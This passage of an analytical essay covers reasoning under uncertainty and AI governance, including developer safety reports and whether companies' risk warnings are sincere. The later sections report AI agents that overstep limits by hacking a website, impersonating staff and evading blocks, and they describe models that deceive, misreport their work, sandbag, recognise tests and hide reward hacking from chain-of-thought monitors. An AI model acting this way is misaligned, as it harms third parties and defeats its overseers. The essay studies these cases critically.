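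Even if officials were wrong about the factory, the strike could have been a reasonable decision given what they knew. But Berger's question about the subway covers only one possible mistake, failing to act on a real threat, and someone who asks only that question will nearly always act. The missiles killed a guard and destroyed a plant that, by one estimate from press reports, supplied at least half of Sudan's medicines. Eric Reeves, an American critic of the Sudanese government, wrote to the *Review* that the strike had also endangered a huge relief operation in southern Sudan. Benjamin replied that Sudan had not interrupted the aid.

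Striking al-Shifa in 1998 on evidence that the government could not defend in public may have made it harder to act on better evidence later. The commission thought that the nature of the al-Shifa evidence, along with the strikes' failure to kill bin Laden and the scandal then surrounding Clinton, probably affected later decisions about using force against bin Laden. Berger denied feeling constrained.

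Officials could also have checked the evidence before the strike. The Nation's *Close, But No Cigar* questioned the rush, since nobody could move a chemical plant in a day or so and the United States had diplomatic relations with Sudan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb first, ask questions later?* adds that the planners did not consult people who knew about chemical manufacturing or Khartoum. A request for an inspection might have given Sudan time to move any chemicals, but the agent could have tried to collect more soil. The strike on the Afghan camps had a deadline, because the CIA expected al-Qaeda's leaders to gather at one of them. The strike on the factory had no deadline, and Pillar wrote that the intelligence did not point to a specific plan to use chemicals. The soil sample therefore justified investigating al-Shifa urgently, but probably not bombing it.

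### Pascal's mugging

Berger knew that nerve gas is deadly without relying on the CIA's agent. High stakes cause a stranger problem when the source of a claim is also the source for how much is at stake.

In a 2007 blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a man who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless a passer-by gives him five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the man can name a number so large that even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to outweigh five dollars. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth betting on.

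*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives the deal an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Because the mugger chooses L, he can push the action threshold, C/L, below any nonzero probability Pascal assigns.

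Most people's first reply to Pascal's mugger is that bigger promises are less believable. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that Bostrom's Pascal says this himself about an earlier offer of money, and that the mugger oddly doesn't object. If a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to be true, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. Liars also have a reason to choose enormous numbers, so the false-report rate is higher for larger claims. But that rate cannot rise above 100%. If a real magician would certainly make the same offer, the mugger's word is at worst no evidence, which leaves Pascal with his prior. To defeat the mugger, that prior would have to shrink as fast as the numbers grow, and the mugger can name a vastly larger number with only a few more words.

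The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the prior might shrink that fast because very few people can ever decide the fate of N others. The prior probability of being one of them should therefore be roughly 1 in N. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could penalise such claims even when they are probable enough to take seriously. For a large enough N, no observation a human could make would overcome the penalty. Hanson's argument also doesn't obviously apply to Bostrom's mugger, who promises the extra days to Pascal alone.

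Pascal could resolve never to give in to threats, but *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this works only against Yudkowsky's mugger, because Bostrom's mugger offers a reward. He could suppose that some other magician is just as likely to reward him for keeping his wallet, but the two possibilities cancel exactly only if the mugger's word is no evidence. He could ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, but then anyone could justify ignoring a real risk by dividing it into parts that each fall below the cutoff. Or he could put a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be, which implies that beyond some point, saving more lives is worth almost nothing.

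In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. This is sensible, because nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller. But Pascal must then estimate how often he makes such mistakes, and that estimate may be wrong too. Getting better at spotting liars is not enough either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint by appealing to the tiny but realistic chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future.

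An official can avoid most Pascal's muggings without solving the philosophical puzzle. The official can treat the size of the stakes as part of the claim and ask what evidence supports that size besides the source's word. Cheney's case was not a Pascal's mugging, because 1% is not a tiny probability and everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do.

### Inductive risk

So far the experts have supplied a probability, and the officials have decided whether it was high enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this division of labour does not work. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought that people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of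 belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept anything. They can report that a drug is 99% likely to be safe and let doctors decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports 99% must already have accepted that figure as right.

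Heather Douglas revived the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and extended it to decisions made before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist who counts doubtful slides as tumours will produce more false alarms, and one who doesn't will miss more real dangers. Douglas thinks the harm from a mistake can affect how much evidence scientists require, but is never evidence about what dioxin does to rats.

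Officials who receive only a final figure may therefore be relying on someone else's judgement about which mistakes matter. If a company's own scientists read the doubtful slides, the company's interest can affect the answer without anyone lying. The experts can reduce this problem by reporting how many cases were doubtful and how counting them the other way would change the result.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

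In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. He wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. All 17 also co-wrote *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in 2025.

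The action threshold supports part of this argument. A highly committal policy has a large C, and if the danger isn't real, it may also do a lot of harm by delaying useful products. So it needs a higher probability of danger to justify it than a precaution with a small C does. Some opponents of early rules go further. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from future AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. They may be right about the estimates, but a government that waits for this reason is still making a choice, which is correct only if the probability of catastrophe is below the threshold.

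In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to requiring proof before governments can make rules, because the companies that the rules would affect hold much of the evidence. A company can delay the rules by withholding its findings or by making sure it has none. The paper quotes standard legal advice that warns employees against putting a product's dangers in writing, since a lawyer might later use the documents in court. Robert Kehoe's rule that leaded petrol should stay on sale until somebody showed it was dangerous had the same weakness.

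Suppose an AI system is 50% likely to be dangerous, and the developer's tests would detect a real danger 80% of the time. If the developer would publish bad news only 10% of the time, the public will hear nothing 92% of the time if the system is dangerous and 100% of the time if it is safe. Silence therefore lowers the probability of danger only from 50% to 48%. If the developer were required to run the tests and publish the results, and did so, a published result showing no danger would lower the probability to 17%. Compulsory disclosure would therefore help developers whose systems are safe.

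A good safety record can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth flight. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would still complete nine in a row 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues propose separating substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work. Process rules would require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, report incidents and allow outside checks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Process rules correspond to the inquiry that costs 2 in the earlier example. Hiscott (2025) makes a similar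 case in *Smokescreen* and adds that the leading developers have already promised to do some of these things voluntarily.

Some of Casper and colleagues' other arguments are weaker. They put the congressional letter about SB 1047 next to similar quotations from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels and invite readers to guess which is which. But people who sincerely and correctly doubted a danger would use much the same words. They also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that it did not list. The authors should have disclosed these ties, and readers have a reason to ask what the article left out, but its argument does not depend on trusting them. Casper and colleagues also call the downside of making some companies do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without estimating what registration or outside assessments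 would cost.

The two sides have since moved closer together. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also asked for expert advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Five of the 17 authors contributed to it. The report argues that evidence includes predictions, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, as well as harms already observed. It also recommends making developers publish more, protecting whistleblowers and using outside evaluators.

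Both sides therefore favour rules that produce evidence, and they disagree mostly about substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing a particular kind of model. In their 2024 article, Bommasani and colleagues proposed four milestones for deciding on such policies, including a list of the ways AI could cause harm and research on how much risk it adds beyond existing technology. Casper and colleagues reply that the milestones are too vague for anyone to say when researchers have reached them, and that an opponent of regulation could always claim they had not.

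## AI developers' evidence that their systems are safe

Hardly anyone except an AI developer has evidence about whether its systems are safe, so it matters a great deal whether the developer has to publish that evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the companies can see: logs of what users ask and how the models answer, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods that shaped each model's behaviour, and the scores from internal tests. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, and they have caught some important mistakes that way, but by then the developer has already decided that the model is safe to sell.

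Developers also use their strongest models before anyone else can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. METR, an outside evaluator, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. In 2026 Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, for at least six weeks before announcing it. Anthropic then shared the model with only a few cybersecurity partners, so most outsiders could not check what the company reported about it.

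### System cards and risk reports

A system card, or model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a model, including its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although Google had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose what its models could do and how it assessed their risks. Google replied that it had tested the model before release. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in his AI newsletter (*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*) that Google published only a quick summary of its tests for dangerous abilities when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. That October, Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon.

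Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers whether the model could help someone make weapons, attack computers or manipulate people, how well its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them, and whether the model might escape human control. For each kind of misuse, Google describes how the harm might occur, what it tested, what outside testers did and what it concluded.

A risk report covers more than one release and sets out a company's argument that the danger from its models, including those only its own staff use, is acceptably low. Laws in California and New York now require reporting on internal use but largely let companies decide what to include. Delaney and colleagues suggest organising the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. For a model that might misbehave on its own, these correspond to whether it is capable of serious harm, whether it shows any tendency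 to attempt it, and whether anything would stop it.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report relies mainly on evidence about one model, Claude Opus 4, and leaves out most of the evidence from after that model's release. Anthropic did this so that the same argument could cover later models with similar abilities. This is a sensible way to write a reusable argument, but evidence from real use is the hardest for outsiders to gather themselves.

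A company that releases a model because it did badly on dangerous tasks is relying on an argument like this:

1. The tests cover the dangers that matter.
2. The scores show everything the model can do.
3. The scores are below the level at which the model would be dangerous.
4. The model will behave in use as it did in the tests.
5. The model is therefore safe enough to release.

If each of the four premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 66% chance that all four were true. If any premise is false, the tests have not shown that the model is safe, although it may still be.

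A structured argument of this kind, with its evidence, is called a safety case. Google DeepMind made one in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. Its researchers tested whether Gemini models could work out facts about their own situation and get round oversight. They argued that a model that failed these tests very likely could not scheme, meaning knowingly and deceptively pursue a goal its developer did not intend.

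By October 2026 Google could no longer rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's threshold for these abilities. It also could not rule out the thresholds for helping with major cyberattacks or biological weapons. Once a model is too capable for its developer to argue that it can't do such things, the case for releasing it rests on its safeguards. According to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google described Argon's safeguards only vaguely, to protect trade secrets.

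### Tests that the developer chooses

A developer decides which dangers to test for and which results to compare, and either choice can mislead readers even when every statement is true. Mowshowitz noticed that Google switched between comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always won. The clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Even if three models were equally good and only chance separated their scores, the newest would beat at least one of the other two 67% of the time.

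Developers' published tests leave out some dangers. A 2026 index of AI companies' safety practices found that xAI had published no data on whether its models could do AI research and that Meta had left out tests of manipulation. It also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models it examined. In such a trial, researchers give some people the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets with a dangerous task. This measures the danger more directly than a quiz about biology, but it is slower and more expensive. Delaney and colleagues mention that Anthropic ran one for Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale.

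Gaps in testing need not be deliberate. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-stakes problems such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use, but the figure for leading universities was only 6%. Sometimes the right test does not exist yet. Many developers watch a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of misbehaviour. A model that can control what it writes there can hide those signs. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its chain of thought better than any current model, but that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for measuring that ability did not exist.

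### Scores that understate ability

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out everything a model can do, for example by giving it suitable tools, fixing trivial errors in its answers and letting it try again. Poor elicitation produces low scores, which in a test for dangerous abilities look like evidence that the model is safe.

In 2025, the way a test was run sometimes greatly changed a model's score. Anthropic tested two versions of Claude on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24. But METR had already got a score of 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, so the difference between testers was ten times the difference between models. Google DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

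The largest gap was in Meta's hacking tests of one of its models. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model was not dangerous turned out to be right, but its tests had not supported that conclusion.

A developer can underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities without cheating. Getting a model to perform at its best takes time and skill, and a tester who stops early will err towards a low score. A company has a commercial reason to keep trying when it wants to advertise a record score on a coding benchmark, but not when a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities would delay a release.

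Developers have improved since then. The reviewers for the 2026 index credited Anthropic with strong elicitation, and noted that the leading companies test versions of their models that do not refuse harmful requests. Outsiders have also continued to find problems. In late October 2026, Trajectory Labs asked 80 agents running on Gemini 4 Argon to answer ten mathematics problems that did not exist. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, the agents could look for answers on the website of Epoch AI, the research group behind the real problems. They searched the site for administrators' passwords, attacked its database and impersonated Epoch AI's staff.

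Epoch AI noticed and let the test continue on a local copy of the site. The agents worked out that it was a copy and more than once got back to the real site after the researchers blocked them. The agents also set up a message board to share methods.

Google had reported that Argon was less prone to overreach, which includes continuing with infeasible tasks. That report can be true despite the attack on a real website, because overreach can become rarer and still be serious when 80 agents are given an infeasible task. But a reader who knew only that overreach had become rarer would not have expected such an attack.

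The British government's AI Security Institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The institute and OpenAI both identified a problem, as OpenAI had announced in September that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. That announcement described what the model could do, while the institute measured what it would do without permission. Neither outside team repeated a developer's own test, so their results cannot show whether the large gaps of 2025 have closed.

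### Thresholds that move

A score means little without a threshold for what counts as too high. Developers set these thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks, and several have reinterpreted or changed them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher collects examples for the Midas Project, which tracks such changes.

xAI had a clear rule in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the rule did not apply to a model for coding. A later model scored 49%.

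In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The company's framework seemed to require extra safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure this ability, which makes it hard to establish whether a model required the safeguards under OpenAI's reading.

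In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations after any material increase in performance. An updated mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told Gallagher's group that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had run more evaluations and that these confirmed the launch was safe.

In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not meet its own safety standards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Insiders rarely admit this, but Karnofsky was explaining why the company had abandoned the commitment, so the admission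 also helped his case.

There is a reasonable argument for changing thresholds, because companies wrote the first ones before anybody knew much about these models, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that the company could not make one-sided commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Competition may be a good reason to release a model, but it is not evidence that the model is safe. If a company would interpret its rules so that any model passes, its announcement that a model has passed is equally likely whether or not the model is safe, which means it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

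### Results without reasons

Readers can check a developer's conclusion only if they know what result would have changed it, and developers often don't say. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its Deep Research product had solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI concluded that the product was not dangerous, but did not say what score would have indicated danger. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests related to weapons, with no human scores for comparison.

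Longer reports have only partly solved this. Mowshowitz often could not tell what the scores in Google's 217 pages meant. He also describes a trend, at Google and elsewhere, towards "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then makes an overall judgement. He thinks the major developers' decisions have been reasonable so far, but that this approach would fail completely at a company that only wanted to look safe. An overall judgement can, however, take account of evidence that no single score captures, and Google lists the main assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control, so critics can challenge them.

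### Models that recognise tests

Unlike drug trials, tests of AI models have to allow for the product recognising that it is being tested. Models increasingly do recognise tests, and Mowshowitz reports that Argon does this much more than earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence on how far it changes Argon's behaviour. In reasoning he quotes, Argon decided not to hijack a compiler, a program that other software depends on, because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason might not apply when it thinks no researcher is watching. Models might also deliberately do badly on a test to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

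In the earlier example, passing a test that catches 80% of dangerous models lowered the probability of danger from 50% to 17%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a dangerous model can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them. A pass then lowers the probability only to 38%. Passing ten such tests lowers it to 33%, and further passes would barely lower it, because a dangerous model that recognises tests would pass them all.

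### How outsiders score the companies

Outsiders cannot see most of the tests, so some grade the companies' promises instead. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

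Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of aviation, but they also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Most frameworks therefore fall well short of what competitors already promise. The scores measure only what the documents commit a company to do, and a company may do more than its framework requires or ignore it.

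The Future of Life Institute tries to grade conduct as well in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause. They also found that almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and that OpenAI had completed outside testing only after broad use by its own staff.

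The institute is an interested party too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, co-wrote the paper that argued against waiting for proof before regulating AI. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said on publication that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the campaigners.

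This is a good reason to give the letter grades less weight, since another panel might have given higher ones. It matters less for specific findings, such as which developers dropped a promise to pause, because the institute publishes its evidence and anyone can look up the old and new policies. The two scorings also overlap, because the institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it graded the frameworks. Their agreement on that subject is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

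Neither can look beyond what the companies choose to publish. The institute admits that it cannot verify their individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A low grade can therefore mean that a company is careless or only that it is secretive, and a high grade depends partly on the company's own unverified claims.

### Admissions by Google and OpenAI

AI companies sometimes publish findings that do not obviously benefit them. In its report on Argon, in a passage that Cheng quotes, Google described how training can teach a model to hide reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run in which this had happened. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's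 solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the training process did not have access to the reasoning, the model continued to mention its hacks about as often as before.

Anyone relying on the model's written reasoning would have concluded that cheating had more than halved, when it had increased. Google calls monitoring that reasoning one of its most effective techniques, so it was publishing evidence of how its own method can fail. Outsiders could not have discovered this without the training records. But the training run was not part of any model that Google sold, so the admission did not damage a product, and it supported Google's advice that other companies avoid training on the reasoning they monitor. The admission is good evidence of how such training can go wrong, but weaker evidence of Google's general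 candour.

OpenAI acted against its commercial interest when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and continued with tasks without asking permission. A company that only wanted to appear safe could have released the model and written a flattering system card.

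OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can fail the company's tests, so a pass is stronger evidence than it would be if every model passed. But OpenAI had something to gain by looking careful. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, two of its models had escaped containment since July and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and another had got into an Australian health database. The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the published accounts did not identify. Developers publish system cards with the models they release, so the public may learn less about a model that failed than about one that passed. Cancelling a release also does not prevent a company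 from using the model internally.

Neither admission shows what the companies left out. Suppose a company's tests find ten serious problems in a year. If it publishes all of them, the public will certainly hear about at least one, but if it publishes each with a probability of only 20%, the public will still hear about at least one 89% of the time. A single disclosure is therefore weak evidence that a company is open rather than hiding most of its bad news.

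### Secrecy, security and expertise

Developers respond to these criticisms by saying that they can't publish everything, because full details of biological tests or safeguards might help somebody make a weapon or defeat the safeguards. Delaney and colleagues, who want much more reporting, agree that publicly describing a company's defences against disloyal staff could help such staff get past them, and suggest sending that part to regulators in confidence. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and Strauss and colleagues note that releasing logs or training data could expose companies to lawsuits.

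Security is a good reason to withhold test questions and the details of safeguards, but a much weaker one to withhold how many tests a company ran, what score would have stopped the release, or why it changed a threshold. Disclosure also carries a real risk of lawsuits, but the people who might sue are often those who most need the information.

Mistral, which failed the institute's index, told Axios that the index penalises its approach of letting customers download its models and add their own safety controls. It argued that anyone can scrutinise an open model, whereas its rivals decide privately what is safe for everyone else. Outsiders can test a downloaded model without the developer's permission, but the download does not give them the developer's training records. Mistral is also still responsible for testing the model before publishing it.

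The developers' best argument is that they know more about these systems than anyone else. Gallagher accepts that this was a reasonable case for letting them lead. She also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for officials to write good technical standards. Ball may well be right, and it would be foolish to judge what a model can do without consulting the people who built it. But expertise does not remove developers' interest in the outcome or protect experts from a mistake they all share. Robert Kehoe, who knew more about lead in the human body than almost anyone alive, was wrong about how much was normal.

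## Whether AI companies' warnings count for less because they may profit

AI companies also make alarming claims. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so many people suspected the warnings were good for business.

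The case for ignoring the warnings has three premises: that warnings of extreme danger raise a company's value or bring it favourable rules, that a company that benefits from such warnings would issue them whether or not the danger was real, and that a statement someone would make either way is not evidence. The last premise is true by Bayes' rule. The first two are claims about business and particular people, so they need evidence. Even if all three were true, they would not show that the danger is a "HOAX", as President Trump has called it.

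### How a warning could pay

Michael Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes the best case that the warnings work as advertising. He argues that companies worth this much must appear to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. An investor who believes AI could do that will easily believe it can handle routine work such as answering emails. Michael Burry, an investor famous for foreseeing the 2008 housing crash, calls the warnings "hype and puffery", according to Goble's *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (2026).

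Serazio thinks the companies want to impress people, but Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, suspects they want to calm them. In June 2026 Daily Sabah quoted him as saying that the companies' talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

A wish to advertise explains a company's boasts much better than its admissions of shortcomings. A company may well gain by predicting that its models will outperform every human expert. It is harder to see what Anthropic gained when Hubinger acknowledged that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning for ensuring that an AI far more capable than people would pursue the goals people intend.

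Other critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that it pushes aside risks such as military AI, which armies already use to kill people. The AP report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), lists other subjects that the companies would find less comfortable than extinction, including data centres' environmental damage, mass surveillance and hacking by AI agents. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, also says the real danger is in the present.

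Hacking does not fit this explanation well, because Coxon drew more attention to it by citing an attack by OpenAI's agents as a reason for alarm. A true warning can also distract people as easily as a false one. Shoker and Whittaker may be right about what deserves attention, but that has little bearing on whether advanced AI could escape human control.

The most popular explanation for the warnings is that the companies want rules that would shut out their rivals. Its best-known supporter is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that he answered Amodei's essay by writing, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern AI, has made similar arguments.

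Sacks has a point, because prices usually rise when competitors agree to produce less, which is why antitrust law restricts such agreements. Amodei had written that government involvement in the companies' discussions would be helpful "for antitrust reasons". Townhall adds that he asked for outside audits but did not mention making companies liable for the harm their products do. An audit costs a small company about as much as a large one, whereas liability grows with a company's sales. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but half if it earns $20 million. A rule that applied only to the largest models would spare small companies this cost until they grew, so the leaders' gain would depend on how Congress wrote the rule.

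Malone's *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* compares the AI companies with the Chicago meatpackers, who supported federal meat inspection from 1891 because it got them back into European markets. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the large packers persuaded it to let the Treasury pay, and their smaller competitors had to meet the new requirements too. This is a good example of an industry profiting from its own regulation, but the packers' profits were not evidence that the meat was clean. European governments had restricted American meat over sanitary worries.

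The warnings plausibly bring the companies some benefits, but it is less clear that these outweigh the harm to the companies. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, the former congressman Adam Kinzinger suspects the companies' motives, but he also blames their frightening predictions for much of the public backlash against data centres. Before Anthropic's share sale, CNBC reported that the company would list a backlash against AI among the risks to investors.

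### Whether the companies would warn anyway

Kinzinger finds it suspicious that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who agree on almost nothing, all backed similar rules within days of Coxon's post. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that the "policy window is open, for now" and that "We intend to use it." This shows the companies chose when to speak. But a company with a true warning would also issue it when people were listening, so the timing is hardly any evidence that the companies would have given the same warning if they did not believe in the danger.

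In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies using the risk of extinction as marketing would encourage their staff to talk about it. He says AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage it instead, and that the most worried employees feel they have to resign before they can speak. Coxon's resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates at length, adds that many executives choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press and admit greater fear in private. If so, the public warnings are milder than what the companies' leaders believe. But companies like to control their message whatever it is, so discouraging employees from talking about extinction is only weak evidence that the official warnings are sincere.

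Whether a warning is sincere also matters less than both sides tend to assume. Suppose AI leaders would believe in a grave danger 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. If they warned only when they believed in it, a warning would be three times as likely if the danger were real, and a listener who had put its probability at 10% should raise that to 25%. If leaders who did not believe in the danger would still warn half the time because it was profitable, they would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, and the listener should move only to 13%.

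A profit motive can therefore remove most of a warning's value. But even proof that the leaders were completely honest would raise the listener's estimate only to 25%, because honest people can be wrong about the future.

### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all three stories about the companies' motives "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

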